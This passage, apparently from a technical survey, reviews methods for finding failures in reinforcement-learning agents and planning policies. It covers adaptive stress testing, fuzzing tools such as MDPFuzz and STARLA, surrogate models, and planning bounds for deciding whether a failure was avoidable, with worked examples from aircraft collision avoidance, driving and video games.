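In 2018, several of the same researchers searched for failures without a predictor. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents did as well as humans on average. The search altered the structure of the mazes to make the agents do as badly as possible. It used derivative-free optimization, which needs only the agent's score on each maze, not the internals of its network, according to DeepMind's 2019 post on both projects, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*.

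The search found surprisingly simple-looking mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. These failures are better evidence of a defect than a crash in heavy traffic, because anyone can see a route through a simple maze. A fair assessment would still have to account for the agent's first-person view and any time limit.

The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different network architectures. A tester who used those agents to decide whether a maze was solvable would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Several agents failing in the same place is weak evidence that success is impossible, especially if they all trained on the same kind of maze.

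### Adaptive stress testing

So far the tester has chosen only how a run begins. Many failures depend on what happens later, such as a gust of wind or a wrong sensor reading. Adaptive stress testing trains a second learner to choose these random events, called disturbances, so that the tested agent fails. The tester supplies a probability model of the disturbances, and the learner looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. If x₀, x₁, and so on are the disturbances and s₀, s₁, and so on are the states in which they occur, the objective is to

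maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x₍T−1₎ | s₍T−1₎), subject to the final state s₍T₎ being a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turned this into a reinforcement-learning problem:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance, and the tested agent responds as it normally would.
3. The learner receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely events cost more.
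4. If the run ends in failure, the learner receives a bonus. If not, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure.
5. The learner adjusts its choices and tries again.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a car crashes after three sensor errors, each with probability 0.1, or after an ordinary event with probability 0.5 followed by a rare one with probability 0.001. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001 and a total log reward of −6.9, and the second has 0.0005 and −7.6, so the learner is trained to choose the first. The miss distance helps early on, when no run fails, because it is the learner's only signal of which runs came close to failing.

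Many simulators don't let a tester set disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a random seed at each step, and the simulator generates the disturbance from it. Their search builds a tree of seed sequences, explores promising branches more often, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. Replaying works only if the same seeds always produce the same run, which many driving simulators can't guarantee.

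They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner controlled how the pilots manoeuvred when they were not following the system's instructions. It found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random testing found none in the same computing time.

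In one of these encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react. The pilot then followed an instruction to climb, which was now wrong because the other aircraft was above. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. In another case, one aircraft was caught between two others, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had any good way to escape.

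The 18% is the share of encounters in which a determined opponent succeeded, starting from situations already likely to lead to a conflict, so it is not a failure rate. The likelihood of a single path is also a poor measure of how common a type of failure is, because a type that can happen in millions of slightly different ways may be more common than the one with the most likely single path.

Lee and colleagues also searched for failures that the tested system has and a baseline system avoids. Both systems run with the same seeds, and the learner gets its bonus if the tested system fails and loses the same amount if the baseline fails. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. The reverse search found 39 near-collisions with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. In some of the 28, TCAS avoided the near-collision by warning the pilots earlier,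 which suggests that ACAS X could have done the same.

But a difference on one sequence of seeds is what Eniser and colleagues call a seed-bug, and the search makes the hindsight problem worse because it tries thousands of possible futures and keeps those where the first system is unlucky and the second is lucky. In the two-lane example, it would report a fault in whichever policy was under test, although the two are equally good.

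Engineers still use adaptive stress testing, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### Pedestrians who walk into stationary cars

Lee and colleagues favoured likely disturbances partly to make the failures more relevant. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, but such swerves are rare. But an unavoidable failure can also be likely, and then the search is rewarded for finding it.

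This happened when researchers applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) extended the scene to two cars and two pedestrians, with the learner controlling the pedestrians' acceleration and the sensor noise. The cars followed fixed driving rules rather than a learned policy, but the search treats both the same way. All 25 failures it returned were of one type, in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

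Corso and colleagues responded by changing the reward. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for assigning responsibility for accidents. Under these rules, the safe distance depends on the speeds, reaction time and braking power of those involved. With no reaction delay, a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where b is its braking deceleration. At 40 km/h and the 0.7 g that Corso and colleagues assumed, this is about 9 metres. A situation is dangerous when both the lengthwise and the sideways distances are too short. From then on, the car's response at each step counts as proper or improper, depending mainly on whether it brakes hard enough.

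Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the steps. Other runs receive a penalty that depends on the share of steps with improper responses. As printed, the penalty grows as that share rises, which would steer the learner away from the runs it should find, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The test used one car and one pedestrian, with 1,000 sequences of disturbances taken from each trained learner. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most collisions it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all when a pedestrian stepped in front of it.

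A second change rewarded the learner for finding failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. In the scene with two cars, the 25 failures now included 4 in which the leading car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The other 15 still involved pedestrians approaching the car.

Whether a car is responsible for a crash under the rules can differ from whether it could have avoided the crash. A car may drive too fast past a crowded pavement and then brake as the rules require when a child steps out. It isn't to blame under the rules, because a response counts as improper only once a collision is imminent, but a slower car could have stopped. In the sensor-noise example, the car is judged by where the pedestrian really was, but another policy given the same false readings might have done no better. The new reward helps remove obviously blameless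 crashes, but the remaining failures still need checking.

### Newer estimates and a commercial lorry

Recent work on failure probabilities mostly tries to find better sampling distributions. An older method, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains this method and combines it with importance sampling. For example, a car might come within ten metres of another in a tenth of runs, within three metres in a tenth of those, and hit it in a tenth of those. The collision probability is then 1 in 1,000, but each step is common enough to measure separately. Subset simulation needs a score, such as distance, that shows how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected such methods because they had only a yes-or-no failure signal.

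Other methods handle starting conditions described by many variables. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds the sampling distribution from simple pieces that each vary mainly in a few directions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a reversible neural network to map a complicated distribution to a simple one, and searches for failures in the simple one. This method improved estimates in simulated car racing and in a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

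Two further papers address how far a tester can trust the result. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a failure predictor on a substitute agent, then corrects it during testing with results from the real one. The tester no longer has to assume that both agents fail in similar situations, although the corrections depend on the situations in which the real agent has run. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate with a guaranteed margin of error at a chosen confidence level after a finite number of runs.

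Researchers have also moved the search methods from simple driving models to a commercial product. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a self-driving lorry by adding errors to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead. In 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours, the lorry never crashed. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of random runs, so results on such models are weak evidence of how hard it is to find failures in a commercial planner.

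Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those, and repeats. They trained each method for 1,000 runs, then evaluated both on 300 new runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of the new runs, but its collisions were all similar and required sensor errors that were far less likely. Diffusion-based sampling caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more likely to happen in reality.

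They classified four of the nine collisions as unavoidable and five as failures of the planner. They counted a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required the lorry to brake at more than 7 m/s², which it cannot do. But the required braking passed this threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact, on average. Braking or steering a few seconds earlier might have prevented the collision, so some of the four may be planner failures too.

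The other five were physically avoidable, since the lorry could still have braked in time. But the planner was working from false positions, and a better planner with the same readings might also have crashed. To find out, a tester would have to run other planners on the same noisy readings, without giving them the other vehicle's true position.

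## Searching for starting conditions on which the agent fails

Adaptive stress testing chooses what happens during a run, whereas most search methods from software engineering change only how the run begins. These methods borrow from fuzzing, in which a program makes small changes to earlier tests and keeps the changed tests that score well. For ordinary software, the score is usually code coverage, so the fuzzer keeps a test if it runs lines of code that no earlier test reached. Coverage is of little use for a neural network, which performs much the same calculations on every input, so testers need another score. The obvious choices have a serious side effect.

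Suppose a car starts 40 metres from a wall that it can't steer around, and can brake at 7 m/s². A perfect driver can stop from any speed up to about 23.7 m/s. The agent brakes late and crashes from any speed above 20 m/s, so only its crashes between 20 and 23.7 m/s are avoidable. If the tester draws speeds evenly between 10 and 40 m/s, about 18% of the crashes are avoidable. If harder impacts reduce the reward more, a search that favours low reward moves towards 40 m/s, where no crash is avoidable.

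### MDPFuzz

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, built a fuzzer that needs only the states the agent passes through and the total reward of each run. It works without the agent's network or its training data:

1. Draw random starts for two hours and run the agent from each. These starts form a collection called the corpus.
2. Estimate how sensitive the agent's reward is to small changes in each start.
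3. Pick a start from the corpus, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Add a little random noise to it, check that the result is valid, and run the agent.
5. If the agent crashes, save the new start as a failure.
6. If it doesn't crash, add the new start to the corpus if the total reward is lower than before the change, or if the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
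7. Return to step 3, and stop after 12 hours.

To measure sensitivity, the fuzzer shifts the start by a small random amount ΔS and runs the agent again. If the reward changes from r to r′, the sensitivity is |r − r′| / ‖ΔS‖, the change in reward per unit of shift. Suppose a shift of 0.5 units lowers the reward from 80 to 50 at one start and from 80 to 79 at another. Their sensitivities are 60 and 2, so the fuzzer picks the first start 30 times as often.

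In the wall example, sensitivity is highest near 20 m/s, where a tiny increase in speed turns a pass into a crash. If every crash carries the same penalty, sensitivity is zero at 35 m/s, because the car crashes either way. This part of the score therefore draws the search to the edge of what the agent can handle. Crashes just past that edge are avoidable if the driver is poor, but a perfect driver's edge is at 23.7 m/s, and every crash past it is unavoidable.

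The fuzzer also needs to recognize unfamiliar runs. Comparing each new run with all earlier ones is slow, taking 157 seconds per run in CARLA once the corpus holds 3,000 sequences. Pang and colleagues instead estimate how densely earlier runs cover each region of the state space. They use a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a cloud of points as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. One mixture describes single states and another describes pairs of successive states. Since only the current state affects what comes next, the density of a whole sequence is

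p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. A low product means that few earlier runs resemble this one. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps it and updates the mixtures. Its density then rises to 0.048, so later runs like it no longer count as new. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds regardless of the size of the corpus.

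The fuzzer counts only crashes as failures, because a single strange decision rarely matters. Pang and colleagues forced a random share of a CARLA agent's steering decisions to the extreme left or right. When they changed 1% of the decisions, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, but when they changed half, 11.5% did. The fuzzer also doesn't change the scene once a run has begun, since moving a car between two video frames would create a sequence that can't happen on a real road.

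Kang and colleagues tested an updated version of MDPFuzz, so their results don't describe this original design exactly.

### STARLA

STARLA, the tool presented in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), searches over whole runs as well as starting conditions. It uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best candidates in a population over several generations. Each candidate is a complete run, written as a list of states and actions.

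STARLA favours runs with a low total reward, runs that a learned predictor rates as likely to contain a failure, and runs in which the agent was undecided. It measures indecision by the gap between the probabilities of the agent's chosen action and its second choice, averaged over the run. A small gap suggests that a slight change could make the agent choose a different action. STARLA keeps the best runs on each of the three scores rather than adding the scores together, so a run with a high reward can still be kept if the predictor rates it as likely to contain a failure.

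The predictor is important because reward can be a poor indicator of failure. In CartPole, one of the tasks Zolfagharian and colleagues use, the agent earns a point for every step until the run ends. They count a failure only if the cart runs too far along the track, and treat a falling pole as a normal ending. An agent that drops the pole immediately therefore gets a very low reward without failing.

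The predictor for CartPole was trained on 1,500 runs from random starts and 611 runs from the agent's training, favouring late training runs because they are closer to the finished agent's behaviour. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input lists the kinds of state that occurred in the run, but not their order.

STARLA groups states by their Q-values, which are the agent's network's estimates of the future reward for each action. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, their Q-values fall in the same interval. With intervals of width 5, a state with Q-values of 12 for "left" and 7 for "right" is grouped with one that has 14 and 6, but not with one that has 16 and 7, because 16 is in a higher interval. Zolfagharian and colleagues say their approach needs the training data but not the agent's internals. However, it still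 needs the Q-value of every action, which many finished products don't expose.

These groups also let STARLA splice runs together. It picks a random state in one run, finds another run that contains a state from the same group, and swaps everything that follows the two states. This requires no simulation. STARLA also occasionally changes a state slightly, for example by altering the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from there.

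A spliced run may be impossible in practice, so STARLA executes the final candidates. If the agent chooses a different action from the candidate's, STARLA shows it the candidate's recorded state in place of the real one. It discards the candidate if the agent still chooses differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the two states are very similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of cases in CartPole. But that limit allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two lists of numbers. Cosine distance also ignores size, so a cart with twice the displacement, speed and tilt would count as identical. Some of the failures may therefore depend on a false reading that the agent would never have received.

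### Surrogate models of the agent

A surrogate model predicts the result of a test without running the simulator. Uesato and colleagues used one to pick the most dangerous of thousands of random starts. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses the predictions to change a start step by step. Its tool, Indago, trains a neural network on the starts and outcomes recorded while the agent was learning. Failures become rare late in training, so Indago gives them extra weight. If there are too few failures to learn from, the network can instead predict how close the agent will come to failing.

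One of their tasks is a car park with 20 spaces. A start specifies the target space, the occupied spaces, and the position and heading of the agent's car. Indago can begin from a start on which the agent failed during training:

1. Make several slightly different copies of the start and reject any that break the rules of the car park.
2. Use the network to predict the chance of failure from each copy.
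3. Keep the start with the highest prediction and repeat until the time is up.
4. Run the agent from the final start.

This procedure is called hill climbing. Indago can also use a genetic algorithm, which mixes the settings of two starts.

Choosing changes at random wastes many predictions. Indago can calculate how much a small change in each setting would raise or lower the predicted chance of failure, then change the setting with the largest effect. For example, the agent may have learned to park from a starting position where it once failed, but still fail if the car faces the opposite way. If the heading has the largest effect, Indago turns the car.

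Old training results can be misleading because the finished agent may succeed where an earlier version failed. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the finished agent on 4,547 recorded starts from the car park. On 71 of them the earlier version had failed and the finished agent passed, and on 20 the earlier version had passed and the finished agent failed. If the simulator has no random events, the earlier success proves that each of those 20 starts is solvable, even if the earlier agent succeeded through a lucky exploratory move.

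Indago learns only from the start and the outcome, but Xu and colleagues also use what happened in between. They train a world model, a network that predicts how a run unfolds one step at a time. It predicts the agent's next action, the resulting observation and reward, whether the run ends, and whether it ends in failure. For a new start, the model generates several imagined runs. The score of each imagined run is

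sum over steps of (probability that the run ends at this step) × (predicted chance of failure if it does).

If a run has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, 40% at the second and 40% at the third, and the predicted chances of failure at those steps are 10%, 60% and 90%, its score is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.62. The score of a starting condition is the average score of the runs imagined from it. The model is trained on the agent's behaviour in the training log, not on the finished agent, so its predictions may partly reflect weaker versions of the agent.

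A search guided only by predicted failure can return many nearly identical starting conditions. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago with a second objective that rewards differences between starting conditions.

### Looking for failures of different kinds

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, which uses two neural networks to measure how new a situation is. One network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the output of the other, the target, on the situations seen so far. The predictor becomes accurate on familiar situations but makes large errors on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a novelty score. CureFuzz combines this score with a preference for starting conditions that are likely to lead to crashes.

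SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping repetitive runs early. Kang and colleagues explain that it uses a Siamese network to compare the states in the current run with a stored sample of earlier sequences. The network applies the same calculations to both inputs and measures how much the results differ. SeqDivFuzz then decides whether to continue by a vote over several comparisons. This saves the most time when each step is slow to simulate. But two runs may look alike for a long time before one of them fails. If a robot walks normally for 200 steps and then trips over a new kind of obstacle, stopping the run at step 100 would miss the failure.

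Quality-diversity search keeps the best result it finds for each kind of behaviour. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni et al., 2024) was the first paper to apply it to testing policies. For a lunar lander, a tester might divide runs by horizontal position and speed at touchdown, with ten intervals for each, which makes 100 cells. The search changes an earlier starting condition, runs the agent, and finds the cell that matches the result. If the new run is worse for the agent than the one stored in that cell, the new run replaces it. Runs are compared only within a cell, so the search can keep a mild crash on the right even after finding a terrible one on the left.

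Diffusion-based testing generates starting conditions from scratch. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data, which here comes from normal runs. The version that Kang and colleagues tested then adjusts the model to favour starting conditions that lead to unusual final states. Training on normal runs is meant to keep the tests realistic, while the reward for unusual final states pushes them towards rare failures.

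### Prior Random Testing

Most of these scores are less useful for a very good agent. In CartPole, every run that lasts the full 500 steps earns the same reward, so reward can't be used to tell which successes were nearly failures. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random runs. Their method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly over the range of possible starts and begins with those a person would expect to be hardest. It uses neither rewards nor states.

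With one variable, the tester places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes to 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test. The one after that goes to 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap between tests, which is only 0.2 away from the nearest. Tests often land at the ends of the range under this rule because a point there has a neighbour on only one side.

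Finding the emptiest spot is much harder with many variables, so the method sets one variable at a time. It finds the variable with the widest gap relative to its range and chooses a value in that gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values for that variable and repeats this with the remaining variables. With four variables and about 625 earlier tests, it keeps the nearest fifth each time, which leaves 125 tests, then 25, then 5. A little randomness in each choice keeps the tests from forming a grid.

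Favoring the ends of the range is useful because extreme starts are often the hardest. For example, a lunar lander is harder to control after a strong initial push. In MountainCar, the hardest start is in the middle of the range, at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so Lin and colleagues rearrange the range to make the method try that start first. They suggest similar rules for other tasks, such as favoring more vehicles in CARLA and larger obstacles in BipedalWalker.

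In the wall example, Prior Random Testing would almost immediately select a starting speed of 40 m/s and report an unavoidable crash. But if the tester first limited the range to speeds from which a perfect driver can stop, the method would select about 23.7 m/s and expose the late braking. Aiming for the hardest starts therefore works well only if the tester knows that those starts are solvable.

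### Why the search drifts towards unsolvable starts

The other methods share this problem to varying degrees, because none of their scores measures whether another policy would have succeeded.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the search favours |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | states and total reward | sensitive starts, lower reward, unfamiliar runs |
| STARLA | training runs, states, actions, rewards, the value of each action | low reward, predicted failure, indecision |
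| Indago | starts and outcomes from training | predicted failure |
| DreamTest | step-by-step records of training | failure in imagined runs |
| CureFuzz | states and rewards | unfamiliar situations, crashes |
| SeqDivFuzz | states during the run | runs unlike earlier ones |
| Quality-diversity search | states, actions and rewards | the worst run of each kind |
| Diffusion-based generation | data from normal runs, final states | unusual endings |
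| Prior Random Testing | knowledge of which starts are hard | the hardest starts, then untested regions |

Testers usually can't calculate the excess failure probability, P(π, s) − Pmin(s), so most searches use P(π, s) itself or a substitute such as low reward.

A predictor trained on results from earlier versions of the agent can rank starts that no agent could survive above starts where failure is avoidable. In the wall example, some earlier versions probably stopped in time from 22 m/s, but every version crashed from 30 m/s, so the predictor assigns a higher probability of failure to 30 m/s.

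Rewarding novelty reduces repetition, but the search can still favour unsolvable starts. Once CureFuzz has recorded many crashes from starts at 35 m/s, similar crashes no longer count as new. But a start with a lorry parked across the road or the car on ice may be unsolvable in a new way, and it scores highly when it first appears. In quality-diversity search, an unsolvable start can also replace a real bug. If a cell holds an avoidable crash with a reward of −150 and the search finds an unavoidable one for the same cell with a reward of −300, it discards the avoidable crash.

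Some methods restrict the starts in advance. Biagiola and Tonella describe rules that are meant to make every start in the car park solvable. No car may occupy the target space, and the agent's car must begin within set distances of the centre. The program applies the rules after every change. Otherwise, combining two solvable starts could create an unsolvable one, for example if the target is space 9 in one start and a parked car occupies space 9 in the other. But a run also fails if it takes too long, and the rules don't guarantee that the car can park in time.

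Pang and colleagues define a bug as a crash from a solvable start, and set rules for each simulator to keep its starts solvable. In BipedalWalker, the ground is flat at the start and between any two obstacles. In CARLA, the agent's car starts at rest and other vehicles are not supposed to drive into it, so it can always avoid a collision by standing still. That is enough to make the start solvable because Pang and colleagues count only collisions as failures. It would not be enough under the failure condition that Kang and colleagues use, because a car that stands still never reaches its destination. For aircraft, Pang and colleagues cap the speed at 1,100 feet per second and state that they use only starts with an escape. The cap alone can't ensure an escape, since two aircraft might start too close together.

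Lin and colleagues check solvability more directly. They report solving the hardest starts in each of their tasks, and they published separate agents for the three tasks whose ranges they changed. They found their hardest MountainCar start solvable, although Kang and colleagues excluded the same start as invalid. Their lunar lander also recovered from pushes of up to 1,500 units in each direction, so if the units match, the range of 1,000 that Gross and colleagues used was probably not too harsh.

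Lin and colleagues succeeded on the starts they picked as the hardest, and conclude that every failure within the range is the agent's fault. This follows only if those starts really are the hardest. Suppose a car has to cross a stream of traffic and can't change speed much. It may get across ahead of a lorry if it starts fast, or behind the lorry if it starts slowly, but hit the lorry if it starts at any speed in between. No agent could then avoid a crash from the middle of the range, even though both ends are solvable.

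STARLA's final execution shows that the agent can fail in the way the search predicted, but not that another policy would have survived. The novelty scores of CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz don't show this either, so Kang and colleagues needed their second agent to test it.

### Starting from a run that succeeds

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most unsolvable tests by finding a successful run first. They tested agents that play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario must reach the end of a level without touching an enemy or falling into a pit. Their program finds the run by depth-first search. It tries one action after another from the beginning of the level, and whenever Mario dies, it goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The actions that eventually reach the end form the reference run, which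 doesn't have to be fast or elegant.

The dead ends show where the level is dangerous. If the search had to back out of an action at a state on the reference run, that state is a boundary state. An agent can still succeed from there, but at least one action can lead to a position from which every policy fails.

Each test replays the reference run up to a boundary state, then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if Mario dies within those steps. Tappler and colleagues also start tests slightly before and after the boundary states, but always on the reference run. They leave out the losing positions next to the run because any agent would fail from there.

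The rest of the reference run shows how to succeed from each of these starts. It used only running and jumping to the right, which every tested agent could do. Even so, the agent with the most available moves failed about 38% of the basic tests, and the one with the fewest failed 10%.

The reference run may have been lucky, which weakens this evidence. To learn what an action can lead to, the search repeats it log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) times, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome and c is the desired confidence. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions. But c is only the confidence of seeing one particular outcome. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions have only about a 30% chance of showing all ten.

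Another set of tests has weaker safeguards against starting the agent in a situation no agent could survive. These tests go back a few steps from a boundary state, force every possible combination of actions over those steps, and then hand control to the agent. The forced actions can take the game off the reference run. Tappler and colleagues reject a test if these actions consistently end the run, but Mario may still be alive and already falling into a pit when the agent takes over.

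They also use the reference run to create varied starts for measuring performance. A genetic algorithm inserts, removes and changes actions, and gives higher scores to runs that reach new states, collect reward and finish quickly. Unlike most of the scores in the table, this one favours high reward, so it steers the search towards states from which good results are possible. The agent then takes over at different points along these runs, and the tester compares its average reward with the reward the original actions produced from the same points.

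The approach needs successful runs, either from a search that can solve the task or from another source. In Super Mario Bros. the search took a few minutes, while training the agents took days. A driving simulator is harder to search because it is slow and steering is continuous. Tappler and colleagues suggest basing altered runs on human demonstrations where available. Researchers in AI planning often collect varied test states by random walks instead, which provide no successful run to show that a failure was avoidable.

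## Showing that a failure was avoidable by finding a better course of action

When a test state comes from fuzzing or a random walk, the tester has to look for a successful run after the agent fails. Steinmetz and colleagues studied this search in classical planning, a branch of AI in which nothing happens by chance and the planner has a complete description of the task. A state gives the value of every variable, such as the location of each lorry and parcel. An action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, effects on the variables, and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Since nothing is random, the tester can find a policy's score from a state by running the policy once from that state.

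They score a run either by whether it reaches the goal or by the total cost of its actions, which they set to infinity if the agent never gets there. If the agent reaches the goal by a wasteful route, the state counts as a bug only when runs are scored by cost.

### What bounds can and can't prove

Planning researchers have many ways to put limits on Vbest(s), the best possible cost from a state. An optimistic bound, h(s), is never higher than the best cost. For a road journey, the straight-line distance is an optimistic bound. A pessimistic bound, H(s), is never lower than the best cost. The length of any route that someone has already found is a pessimistic bound. Together they give

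h(s) ≤ Vbest(s) ≤ H(s).

Suppose the agent drives 20 km, the straight-line distance is 9 km, and the tester knows a route of 13 km. The best route is at most 13 km, so the agent drove at least 7 km too far and the state is a bug. If the shortest route the tester knows is 24 km, the best route could be anywhere from 9 to 20 km, and if it is 20 km, the agent made no mistake.

The general proof has the same two cases:

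1. If H(s) is lower than the agent's cost V(π, s), then Vbest(s) ≤ H(s) < V(π, s), so s is a bug.
2. If H(s) is equal to or higher than V(π, s), the best cost may be exactly V(π, s). This fits the pessimistic bound. It also fits the optimistic bound, because h(s) can't exceed a cost that the agent achieved. The agent may therefore be optimal, and the bounds can't confirm a bug.

Bounds therefore confirm a bug only when H(s) < V(π, s), which in practice means finding a better solution than the agent's. The optimistic bound does not appear in this condition, so decades of research on better optimistic bounds do not directly help confirm bugs.

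However, optimistic bounds can show that the agent was not at fault. If h(s) equals the agent's cost, no policy could have done better. When the only question is whether the agent reaches the goal, an optimistic bound is a test for dead ends, states from which no plan reaches the goal. If the test identifies a state as a dead end, the failure was unavoidable. If it doesn't, the state may be solvable or may be a dead end that the test missed.

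### Why comparing two states adds nothing

Steinmetz and colleagues proved that using the bounds to compare two states never confirms a bug that the simple test H(s) < V(π, s) would miss. In such a comparison, the agent is at fault if a small change to the start makes it do much worse but can't have made the task much harder.

| | Agent's cost | Optimistic bound | Pessimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
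| Original state | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Changed state | 20 | 9 | 13 |

In this invented example, the best cost can have risen by at most 5, from 8 to 13. The agent's cost rose by 10, so the changed state must be a bug. The last row alone shows this, because 13 is less than 20.

To see why this always happens, suppose the simple test fails because the pessimistic bound for the changed state is 20 or more. The optimistic bound for the original state is at most 10, since the agent achieved 10. As far as the tester knows, the best cost may have risen by 10 or more, which would explain the whole increase in the agent's cost, so the comparison fails too.

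The tester can also look for a change that makes the task much easier but barely improves the agent's result. Suppose the lowest possible cost was at least 20 before the change and is at most 12 after it, while the agent's cost fell only from 22 to 21. The changed state is a bug, but again the simple test already shows this, because 12 is less than 21.

The theorem applies only to bounds that the tester calculates for each state separately, so it doesn't rule out using information about how two states are related. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, calculate how much easier one state is than another. If one state has a plan of cost 5 and another is easier by at least 2, the second has a plan of cost 3 or less, even if nobody has looked for it. The tester can then use 3 as a new pessimistic bound for the second state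 and compare it with the agent's cost as before.

### Ways to find a better plan

The simplest search uses the tested agent itself. The lookahead oracle of Steinmetz and colleagues starts at a state from which the agent failed, tries every sequence of up to two actions, and lets the agent continue from each resulting state. If the agent then reaches the goal from any of them, it could have avoided the failure by changing only its first one or two decisions.

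With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 two-action sequences. The policies in the experiments typically took at least 0.2 seconds per decision, so 100 runs of 100 steps each would take over half an hour. The search therefore stops at two actions. It finds no better course of action if the agent makes the same mistake from every state the search reaches.

A second oracle uses Aras, a program that improves existing plans, described in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010). Aras removes actions that a plan doesn't need. It also builds a graph of states close to the plan and looks for the shortest path through it. Aras needs a plan to start from, so it can't help when the agent never reaches the goal, but it could show that a timeout was avoidable. If the agent reaches the goal after 230 steps under a limit of 200, and Aras shortens the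 plan to 190, another policy could have met the limit.

If the agent can undo every action, the tester doesn't need to search for a successful plan. The test states come from random walks that begin in a solvable state, so the agent can always return to that state and follow a plan from there. This makes every test state solvable, so every failure is a bug.

Going back also gives an upper bound on the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the test state. Suppose the agent reaches the goal from the original state at a cost of 12, and the random walk to the test state has a cost of 3. If retracing the walk also has a cost of 3, the agent could go back and follow its original route for a total of 15, so it has a bug if its own route from the test state has a cost of 20. A warehouse robot can often drive back the way it came, but a falling robot or a skidding car can't, so the method rarely applies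 to simulators with realistic physics.

### How many failures were avoidable

Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural-network policies in ten planning domains. A domain is a family of similar tasks, such as delivering parcels with different numbers of lorries, and one trained policy can handle all the tasks in its domain. They tested each policy only on tasks that it had solved from the usual initial state.

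Random walks of at most five actions produced up to 200 test states for each task. The walks favoured actions after which the agent needed a longer run to reach the goal. Any neighbouring state from which the agent failed also became a candidate. A filter kept a state only if it contained a pair of variable values not yet in the collection, and a quick check removed obvious dead ends.

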